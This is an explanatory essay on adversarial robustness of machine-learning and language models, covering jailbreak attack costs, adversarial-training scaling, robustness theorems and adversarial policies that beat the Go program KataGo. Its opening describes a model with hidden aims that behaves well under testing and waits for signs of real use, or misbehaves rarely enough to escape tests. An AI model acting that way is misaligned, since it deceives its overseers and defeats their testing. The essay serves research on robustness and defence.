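| **What the model can do** | A classifier trained on photographs mislabels many sketches | The injury classifier passes a sentence written to fool it |
| **What the model tries to do** | A chatbot habitually agrees with its user | A model behaves well in every test and waits for a sign that it is no longer being tested |

Ziegler discussed the bottom-right cell in episode 17 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, and described two ways a model with hidden aims could get through training. It could wait for some striking change that shows it is in real use. If it can't tell training from real use, it could instead misbehave at random, but so rarely that testers are unlikely to notice. A model that misbehaves once in 10 million outputs has about a 1% chance of being caught in a test of 100,000. Over 100 million outputs in real use, it would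 misbehave about ten times. No special input triggers this random misbehavior, so searching for bad inputs would not expose it.

The evidence so far favours two axes over three categories. The columns matter because average-case improvements often don't carry over to the worst case, as happened with the CLIP models. The rows also matter within the worst-case column. HARC, the training method that links a language model's harm signal to refusal, helped the smaller Llama model much less against an attack that left hardly any harm signal to link. Treating worst-case reliability as a third category would give no reason to expect this difference between attacks. But HARC worked better against the same attack on the larger Llama, so the pattern is only suggestive.

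The two worst-case cells also call for different tests. A model that is waiting for a chance to act on a hidden aim has that aim on every ordinary input, even though it acts on it only once. If researchers could read a model's aims from its activations, they might detect the danger without finding the trigger. The injury classifier has no hidden aim, so its makers have to find the sentences it fails on or prove that none exist.

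A supporter of the third category can argue that worst-case failures need their own methods, whether they come from ability or motivation. Sampling and retraining are often enough for the average case, while the worst case calls for deliberate attacks, proofs or limits on the damage. Theorems about the trade-offs involved in worst-case accuracy may add a further difference, if they show that it is harder to reach even in principle. But worst-case reliability could need different methods and still be a second axis rather than a third category, and those methods don't show whether a failure came from ability or motivation.

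The objective for adversarial training gives another reason to place average-case and worst-case reliability on one axis, because it allows for every degree between them. If the set $S$ of allowed changes contains only "no change", the objective is the ordinary average. As $S$ grows, the objective counts more of the damage an attacker could do at each input, until the attacker can replace the input entirely and only the single worst input matters. Real attackers fall between these extremes.

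## The view that robustness is a relation between attacker and defender

An attacker's success depends on their time and computing power as well as on the model. A model that withstands a single attempt may break after a week of attempts on a large computer. On the fourth view, robustness is therefore the amount of time and computing power needed to break a model, and this amount changes whenever attackers or defenders commit more resources or find better methods.

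This would explain why attacks still succeed after more than a decade of work on defences. If both sides gain equally from progress, the success rate stays flat even though both have improved a great deal. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls a fixed balance the natural guess from the general pattern. It would be surprising if the systems of 2040 fell to attacks from 2020, but they may well fall to attacks invented in between. A flat success rate can therefore hide progress. UK AISI's testers broke both of the commercial systems they compared, so a success rate would rank the two as equal, although the second took far longer to break.

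### Measuring the price

Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to jailbreaks by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses. It tested three kinds of search against three sizes of the Qwen2.5 chatbot. The table shows the average number of operations per request, in trillions, that each kind of search needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests.

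| Kind of search | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by the model's parameters | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

The search guided by parameters took 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. Most of that increase comes from running a larger model, because the search runs its target many times at each step and the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. The search needed only about a third more steps to break the largest model.

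A sensible attacker would still use the templates. Against the largest model, they cost about 6% as much as the parameter-guided search and succeeded on 94% of the requests within ten attempts, compared with 99% for the smallest model. A model's robustness is best measured by the cost of the cheapest attack on it, which rose less than threefold from the smallest model to the largest.

Attackers can also save money by reusing work. Attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues computed on one model succeeded on 15% of requests against another, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Any measured price is an upper limit, because somebody may find a cheaper method. Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped at ten attempts and did not design attacks for particular defences, so the true prices are probably lower.

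### What more computation buys an attacker

Howe and colleagues measured how the success rate changes as an attacker spends more on each input. It rose smoothly with computation for all the families, sizes and attacks they tested. They described the curves with a formula for the odds of success:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = c\,k^{a}$$

Here $p$ is the attack success rate, $k$ is the attacker's computation, and $c$ and $a$ are constants fitted to each model. If $a$ is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time, four times the computation raises the success rate to 2%, 10,000 times raises it to 50%, and 100 million times raises it to 99%. Under this formula, more computation always raises the success rate, so a measured rate applies only to the amount of computation used.

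Attack success follows a similar pattern as the number of attempts grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses an earlier finding that the negative logarithm of the average jailbreak success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts. When the success rate is close to 100%, this quantity nearly equals the failure rate, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts failures by about the same factor. Researchers have also built attacks that use a language model to search for jailbreaks, so attackers benefit from better models too.

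Howe and colleagues found that larger models usually took more computation to attack, even relative to the computation used to pretrain them. Adding computation also tended to help the attacker less against larger models, though not for every task and attack. Larger Pythia models took more steps to break than smaller ones, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

Adversarial training greatly increased the computation needed to attack Pythia models on the Spam task. Before it, an attack that used a millionth of a model's pretraining computation succeeded 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The training used ten times as much computation as an attack on one input, but the defender had to do it only once.

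### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute an attacker needs to keep the success rate at 2% as the defender does more adversarial training. They plotted the attacker's compute against the defender's on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double their compute whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so attackers could maintain the 2% success rate by increasing their compute by a smaller proportion than the defender did.

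Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 0.5. If the defender uses four times as much compute, the attacker needs only twice as much to keep a 2% success rate. To make the attacker need 100 times as much, the defender must use 10,000 times as much. If both sides use four times as much, the attacker has twice what they need to stay at 2%, and the success rate rises. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attacker used a method, or targeted a position in the text, that the training had not covered.

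Defenders can also move to a larger model. For the same amount of defence compute, larger models take more compute to attack, and Howe and colleagues conclude that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues. Moving to a larger model can matter more than how quickly the compute needed for an attack rises with defence compute at any one model size.

Suppose a developer makes the model ten times larger and does ten times as much adversarial training. With a slope of 0.5, the extra training multiplies the attacker's cost by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If the larger size multiplies it by another 4, the attacker's cost rises 12.6-fold while the defence budget rises tenfold. After six such steps, the defence budget is a million times its original size, and an attack costs about four million times as much as it did at the start. The attacker's cost has grown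 faster than the defence budget even though the slope for each model is still 0.5.

Some of the shift between sizes arises only because a larger model takes more compute to run. In this example, a fixed amount of defence compute allows a tenth as many rounds of training on the larger model, so an attack needs 3.2 times fewer steps. Each step takes ten times as much compute, so the attack takes 3.2 times as much compute overall, even if the larger model is no harder to fool after the same number of rounds. The defender needs exactly that shift of 3.2 to break even, and gains an advantage only if larger models also take more steps to break. The larger models in the experiments reached a given robustness in fewer rounds, which suggests that part of the gain was real.

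The forecast assumes that the trend continues beyond the largest classifier in the study and that attackers keep using the same kinds of search. Generating training attacks with less compute could improve the slopes for the defender. The budgets also measure different things, because the defender's is spent once for the whole model while the attacker's covers a single input. At a 2% success rate, an attacker needs about 50 inputs to expect one success. An attack that works on many inputs would need much less compute per success.

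Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the same experiments to measure how much adversarial training is needed to bring the attack success rate below 10%. For eight Pythia models on the Spam task, the required computation grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). Pretraining computation in this family grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, so adversarial training required a smaller share of it in larger models, falling from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

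This is encouraging for defenders, but the attack always ran for 128 steps, so the result doesn't cover attackers who add steps as models improve. The smaller models also trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated the compute they needed and made the growth look slower than it was. Among the four smallest models, which shared a training schedule, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. When Howe and colleagues trained the models only on random strings, none got below 10%, however much compute went into training.

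### Whether a defender can cover every weakness

More spending by both sides can favour the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed this with a simple model of zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A program has $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds and repairs $D$, each at random. As long as neither has found them all, the attacker can expect to be left with

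$$A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

usable flaws. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker is left with 9 on average. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each, the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. The early increase helps the attacker because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later the defender has repaired nearly everything there is to find.

The defender wins in the end only if fully covering a weak point stops attacks on it and the defender can cover every weak point at once. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fill the sky with enough missiles to block every path, because the missiles would interfere with one another. Suppose each defending missile has a 90% chance of stopping the one it is aimed at. On average, one missile gets through when each side has ten, and 100 when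 each side has 1,000. The attacker's success rate stays at 10%, but the damage grows a hundredfold.

Language models have too many possible inputs for a defender to cover one at a time. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. The defender can cover them only if each correction also protects against many other attacks. Gleave and Greenblatt disagreed about whether corrections to reward models do this.

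In Howe and colleagues' experiments, the protection from adversarial training carried over to other attacks of the same kind. Five rounds of training, each adding 200 attacked examples, cut the attacks' success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. But the training used strings near the end of the input, and no size of model reliably resisted strings placed at the start. Garfinkel and Dafoe give a similar example of a gap in a defence. In 1940, France's fortifications covered only part of its border, and the German army went round them.

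The zero-day model also assumes that no new flaws appear while the two sides search. A developer who replaces a model every few months may lose some of the progress made in finding flaws. New kinds of attack are even harder to account for. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that growth in an existing capability has more predictable effects than the arrival of a new one. Howe and colleagues' curves can show what happens when attackers run the same searches for longer, but not when somebody will invent a better search.

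### Three futures and the cryptography analogy

The three futures to which FAR.AI's essay assigned chances differ in when, if ever, defenders gain a lasting advantage.

- **Solved before transformative AI.** Developers would have robust systems before the stakes became very high.
- **Solved afterwards.** Once much of the economy depends on AI, companies and governments have far more reason to pay for robustness, and AI systems can do some of the research. Attackers gain from the same changes, so defenders would still need a method that is hard to find but very hard to break once they have it. Until then, the first transformative systems would be vulnerable.
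- **Never solved.** Each improvement helps both sides, and even very capable systems stay open to attack. Their owners might have to rely on threats of retaliation or on agreements not to attack, as countries do with nuclear weapons.

The view that robustness is a relation fits the third future best but also allows the second. The essay's main example of such a reversal is cryptography. For most of its history, code breakers kept up with code makers, and in the Second World War both sides read many of each other's messages. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken by 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard of 2001, was still secure in practice when FAR.AI wrote the essay in 2023, despite years of scrutiny.

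That victory may be less complete than it looked, because a long key protects a message only while nobody knows a method much faster than trying every key. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies announced in December 2026 that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They have not said which systems are affected, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) distinguishes these discoveries from the research on newer cryptography that Anthropic published on November 30.

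Even so, defenders in cryptography have an advantage that no one has found for learned systems. The old standard used 56-bit keys, and the new one uses at least 128 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds little work for someone who has the key. The 72 extra bits make a search of every key take about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as long. With the illustrative slope of 0.5 for adversarial training, a defender would need to use more than $10^{43}$ times as much compute to increase the attacker's work by the same factor.

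Parameter count and rounds of adversarial training are the obvious counterparts to key length in cryptography, but the measured gains from increasing either are far smaller than the doubling of an attacker's work that comes with each extra key bit. Defenders can also let a model compute for longer before it answers, but this would work like a longer key only if it increased the attacker's work much faster than the defender's.

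An encryption key works because the intended reader has a secret that the attacker lacks, but a public chatbot has to answer strangers, and an attacker can type anything an honest user can. A developer could require a secret mark on trusted instructions to help against prompt injection, but the model would still have to learn to ignore commands without the mark.

### Why software and people cost more to break

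Treating robustness as the price of an attack, set by a contest between attacker and defender, doesn't explain why the same amount of money goes so much further against a classifier than against an operating system. FAR.AI points out in an essay that major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would let an outsider take them over, yet most attackers can't find one. Learned systems, by contrast, are often alarmingly easy to exploit.

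Supporters can say that defenders of ordinary software have worked longer and spent more. This may explain some of the difference, but image classifiers have also had years of intensive research on defences. Defence spending may achieve more in software because a programmer can often find the faulty line and fix it permanently, whereas adversarial training adjusts a whole network and may leave similar failures nearby. This explanation depends on how the systems work as well as on what each side spends.

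Access explains the difference between models and people better than the difference between models and software. An attacker can copy a model, read its parameters and try millions of inputs, but nobody can do that to a person. FAR.AI's essay suggests that people may have adversarial examples too, which are hard to find because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is hard to inspect. People can certainly be manipulated, and some cult members have lost their possessions, freedom and even lives. Access can't explain the difference from software, because attackers often have a complete copy of the program and can test it as much as they like.

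In a few cases, the attacker's resources don't matter. A program can play noughts and crosses perfectly by working through every possible continuation, and no opponent can beat it, so its robustness is a property of the program alone. For other systems, the difficulty of an attack does depend on both sides, but a theory of robustness also has to explain what determines how much more the defender needs when the attacker's resources grow. Missing competence, a faulty objective and the difficulty of worst-case reliability are all possible explanations, so the relational view can be true without replacing those three.

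## Whether worst-case accuracy is harder in principle

In settings simple enough to analyse exactly, mathematicians can calculate how much robustness a model gains from higher average accuracy, more data, more parameters or more computation. Real photographs and language models are more complicated than any of these settings, so each theorem's usefulness depends on how realistic its assumptions are.

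### From errors in noise to the nearest error

A classifier that makes mistakes on randomly disturbed copies of a picture must have errors somewhere near the original. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how near. Suppose that noise changes every pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, the distance from the original picture to the nearest error is

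$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses that calculation.

The formula works because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can move a picture across it. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the picture has. In a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so an error rate of 1% means the boundary is $2.33\sigma$ from the picture.

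If $\sigma$ is 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. Typical noise moves the picture much further, by about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for a picture with $n$ values, which is 38.8 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values). The classifier classifies the picture correctly under 99% of random changes of that length, but fails on a chosen change 167 times shorter.

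Making the classifier better at handling noise moves the nearest error only slowly:

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the error rate from one in 100 to one in a million would be enormous progress on any ordinary test, but the attacker would only have to change the picture about twice as much. A budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows a total change of up to 12.2 for a picture of this size. Against a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size, as in the earlier example, the attacker can make the full change. To keep the nearest error beyond that distance, the classifier would need an error rate under noise below $10^{-3000}$.

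Ford and colleagues compared the formula with real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and the nearest error an attack could reach. For most pictures, the results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained network differed most, with its nearest errors further away than predicted.

A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, needs no assumption about the boundary. For any classifier with error rate $\mu$ under noise, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, and a flat boundary keeps errors as far away as possible. The theorem applies only to the noisy pictures, so a classifier could still keep its errors far from the clean ones. For example, a network trained against attacks on handwritten digits resisted small changes, but its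 accuracy under strong noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

These results support the unfinished-competence view of what causes adversarial examples, because ordinary errors on noisy inputs are enough to explain them. But they also undermine the view's forecast, because average performance can improve 10,000-fold while worst-case performance barely changes.

### The cost in data

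Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many examples a learner needs. In their main setting, each input is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The average input of one class is a list $\theta$ whose entries are typically about 1 in size, and the average of the other is $-\theta$. Each number also contains random noise with a standard deviation of at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

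One labelled example is enough to reach 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs. The learner uses the example itself as the weights of a linear classifier. Each of the example's $d$ numbers may be mostly noise, but their slight agreement with $\theta$ adds up.

An attacker benefits from the same kind of addition, because the weights contain the example's noise and many small changes that line up with it can together overwhelm the true signal. Averaging more examples cancels the noise and brings the weights closer to $\theta$. Averaging about $\sqrt{d}$ examples gives 99% robust accuracy against an attack that can change each number by a fixed small amount $\varepsilon$.

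Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method can do much better, whatever its model size or computing power. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any classifier's robust accuracy is close to 50%, no better than guessing. With so few examples, the best estimate of each entry of $\theta$ is close to zero because the data are mostly noise. If every estimate is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract the estimates from inputs of one class and add them to inputs of the other. The learner then cannot tell the two classes apart from what it knows.

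Ignoring constants, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) notes that later work extended the gap result to other ways of measuring the attacker's change.

The theorem fits quite well with the view that robustness is unfinished competence rather than a separate kind of property, because plain averaging becomes robust with enough data, without any training against attacks. But developers can't detect a shortage of data from ordinary accuracy, which reaches 99% after a single example.

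The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second setting in which every number in the input is either 1 or −1. Rounding, as in the digit classifier described earlier, undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. A rounding step also reduced the data needed for robustness on real handwritten digits, which are almost black and white, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

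CIFAR-10 did show signs of a data shortage. An adversarially trained network resisted nearly all attacks on its training images but was only 47% accurate on new images under attack. Without attacks, its accuracy on new images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was in resisting attacks.

### A conflict that more data cannot remove

In some settings, even unlimited data would not produce a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed such an example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using two labels, 1 and −1. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and small changes to the input cannot reverse it. There are also many weak features. If there are 10,000 of them, each could average 0.04 for one label and −0.04 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1.

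A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.08 shifts each feature's mean from 0.04 to −0.04, so the weak features now point to the wrong label.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy in this setting has at most 19% robust accuracy. The proof starts from the 5% of inputs on which the strong feature is wrong:

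1. A classifier that makes errors on at most 1% of all inputs must get at least four-fifths of this 5% right. On those inputs, it has to trust the weak features over the strong one.
2. The attacker takes an input whose strong feature is right and reverses the weak features. The result looks exactly like an input with the opposite label whose strong feature is wrong.
3. The classifier therefore trusts the weak features at least four-fifths of the time and gives the wrong answer. It can be right on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is correct, which is 19% of the total.

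A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier, minimising the ordinary loss instead gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the loss under attack gives 95% for both. This is the clearest theoretical support for the view that the training objective causes the vulnerability, since more data or a larger model would only help the classifier use the weak features.

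A classifier can perhaps be both accurate and robust on real pictures. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between pictures of different classes in four datasets. They defined distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack can change a pixel value by only 0.031.

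When different classes are more than twice the attack budget apart, a classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest class is both robust and perfectly accurate, because a picture attacked within the budget is still closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The robust networks they trained did much worse on new pictures than on training pictures, and a standard technique against overfitting narrowed the gap.

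Building their classifier requires knowing where all the pictures of each class lie, including pictures nobody has taken yet. The result therefore shows that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on these collections, but not how to learn such a classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had also acknowledged that networks might rely on fragile features even when a perfect classifier exists.

### The cost in parameters

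Robust classifiers may also need to be larger. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small constant means that the model is smooth, so a small change to the input has only a small effect. They considered a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples, each a list of $d$ numbers, so closely that it also fits random errors in the labels. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant $L$ must satisfy

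$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

For 1,000 examples with $d = 100$ numbers each, a model needs roughly 1,000 parameters to fit the data at all. At that size, $L$ is at least 10. To bring $L$ down to 1, the model needs about 100,000 parameters, or $d$ times as many.

The proof begins with a single smooth function, chosen before anyone has seen the data. In high dimensions, such a function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, a property called isoperimetry. Its chance of fitting all $n$ examples when the labels are random is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula above.

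Bubeck and Sellke speculatively estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small. The estimate depends on guesses about how many dimensions of variation real pictures have and how noisy their labels are.

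The law implies that scale is necessary for robustness, which supports part of the unfinished-competence view, but not that scale is sufficient. A large model can fit the same data smoothly or roughly, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will produce the smooth fit. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues on a random-features model, a simplified kind of network that stays fragile at every size.

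The formula also depends on the ratio of parameters to examples, so doubling both leaves the lower limit on $L$ unchanged. Because larger models are usually trained on more data, even very large ones may be no closer to the size that the law requires.

The law has become more general since 2021. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem had left open an earlier conjecture about two-layer networks with parameters of any size, and Peter reports that Shmalo proved it up to a logarithmic factor in July 2026. Peter also extended the law to dependent examples, such as successive states of a random process. But the factor of $d$ still depends on some form of isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* drops that assumption, and Peter explains that the guaranteed limit then falls to about $\sqrt{n/p}$, so the extra parameters may be unnecessary. The law also doesn't cover a model that stops training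 before it fits the random errors in its labels.

### The cost in computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) showed in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that finding a robust classifier can take too long, even when one exists and the data are sufficient to identify it.

They first argued that a shortage of data is probably not the main obstacle. If at least one of $N$ candidate classifiers is robust, a learner can test every candidate against attacks on the same examples and keep the best one. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of $N$. In Schmidt and colleagues' setting, about $d$ examples are enough. But with $d = 100$ there could be $2^{100}$ candidates, or about $10^{30}$, far too many to test.

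Bubeck and colleagues then constructed a task in which no efficient method of a very broad kind can avoid this problem. The two classes look like the same bell-shaped cloud of points in almost every direction. They are far apart in a few hidden directions, and a classifier that used those directions would be very robust. But the directions are extremely hard to find, because even along them, many of the classes' simple statistics, such as averages and variances, match those of an ordinary bell curve. A simple linear classifier can still separate the classes on ordinary inputs, but small changes to those inputs make it fail.

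The proof covers algorithms that learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples, including gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Any such algorithm needs a number of queries for these averages that grows exponentially with $d$ to find a robust classifier, even if the answers are extremely precise.

Of these results, this one most strongly supports the view that worst-case reliability is a separate kind of property. Ordinary accuracy takes little computation in this task, while robust accuracy is computationally infeasible, even though the data contain enough information for both. Changing the objective wouldn't help, because no efficient algorithm of this kind could minimise the new one.

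But nobody has shown that photographs or text resemble the constructed task. The partial success of adversarial training on pictures suggests that classifying them robustly is easier than the constructed task. The theorem also assumes limits on the learner's computation but not the attacker's, so it has little bearing on whether defenders could make attacks require too much computation.

### A theorem in favour of scale

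In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. They analysed a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. The model is given $N$ examples of a linear relationship between $d$ input numbers and an answer, then predicts the answer for a new input.

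The attacker can shift the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to $\rho$. Zhang, Zhang and Liu proved that the expected loss under the worst such shift is at most

$$\text{ordinary loss} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

plus a small term that shrinks as $N$ grows. $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $\rho$, $m$ or $N$. The capacity $m$ is the size of each attention head, one of the units that make up the layer. For a fixed acceptable increase in loss, the shift that the model can safely withstand grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$, so a model with four times the capacity can withstand twice the shift.

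The proof bounds how quickly the model's loss can change as the task changes, then uses this to bound the damage from a shift. It assumes that this sensitivity falls in proportion to $\sqrt{d/m}$ as the heads get larger. The theorem therefore shows what follows if larger models are smoother, but doesn't establish that training makes them smoother.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu also tested 21 language models with 0.1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The models had to label statements as safe or unsafe after seeing a few labelled examples, some of them mislabelled. Each model's score was the largest share of wrong labels at which its accuracy stayed above 70%. The table shows the results for the chatbot versions of Qwen2.5.

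| Parameters | Head size | Layers | Score with 4 examples | Score with 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Robustness rose with size up to 3 billion parameters, but the 7-billion model did worse. Zhang, Zhang and Liu note that the 3-billion model has more layers and suggest that capacity adds up across layers. But with eight examples, the 7-billion model also scored below the 1.5-billion one, and their suggestion can't explain that because the two models have the same head size and number of layers. In the Pythia family, a 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 0.22 and a 1.4-billion one scored 0.31.

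Across all 21 models, the score had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy when every label was right. The scoring rule produces part of this correlation. A model that starts below 70% accuracy can't stay above 70% with wrong labels added, so weak models automatically score close to zero. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that competence brings robustness than it appears.

Scores above 0.5 are also hard to interpret. When most labels are wrong, a model that learned only from the examples should start to follow the reversed rule. A high score may therefore mean the model ignored the examples and relied on its earlier training. This would still help against false examples, but it isn't the mechanism in the theorem. The scores also don't fit the paper's statement that the experiment flipped at most half of the labels.

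The experiment tests a much weaker attacker than those who use jailbreaks or computed strings. Those attackers search for an input that makes a particular model fail, whereas wrong labels only make the examples less informative. Zhang, Zhang and Liu call their experiment a qualitative stress test and leave real adversarial prompts to later work.

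## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Researchers can use the board game Go to test a case that the theorems leave out, in which real attackers face a system that plays far better than people. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

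### Why Go should favour the defender

An attacker in Go can only place a stone or pass, while someone attacking a chatbot can type anything. The conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues constructed also can't arise in Go, because perfect play does at least as well against a strange opponent as against a strong one.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play, playing millions of games against itself. When it finds a weakness in its own play, it loses games, and training corrects the weakness. Idealised forms of self-play provably end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, self-play can fail to reach such a strategy when strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but earlier research had suggested that these cycles become rarer in games like Go as players improve.

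KataGo also looks ahead before it moves. Its neural network estimates how good a position is and how likely each move is to be the best one. The search then explores possible continuations, each time following the move with the highest value of

$$\bar{V} + \alpha\,\pi\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $\bar{V}$ is the average estimate for the positions explored after that move, and $\pi$ is the probability the network gives the move. $n$ is the number of times the search has tried this move, $N$ is the total number of tries for all moves, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The second term grows for moves the search has rarely tried, so the search should eventually correct a wrong initial estimate. Go programmers call each try a visit and measure the amount of search in visits.

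### An adversary that plays badly

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a small network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. The training differed from self-play in three ways:

- The adversary played only against KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
- When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In ordinary self-play, a program assumes that its opponent thinks as it does.
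- It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. After that, KataGo got more and more search.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo was set to use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A small search of eight visits per move cut the adversary's win rate to 15%, but a version that used more computation to simulate KataGo's search still won 88%. When Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

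They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a second adversary that used a different strategy. This "cyclic" adversary also beat the original KataGo, the version in the table.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary played only 50 games at that level, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Even the low end is remarkable, because the adversary loses to human amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo.

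Training the cyclic adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and a version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. This comparison matters because an attacker with as much computation as KataGo's developers could train another KataGo and win half the time.

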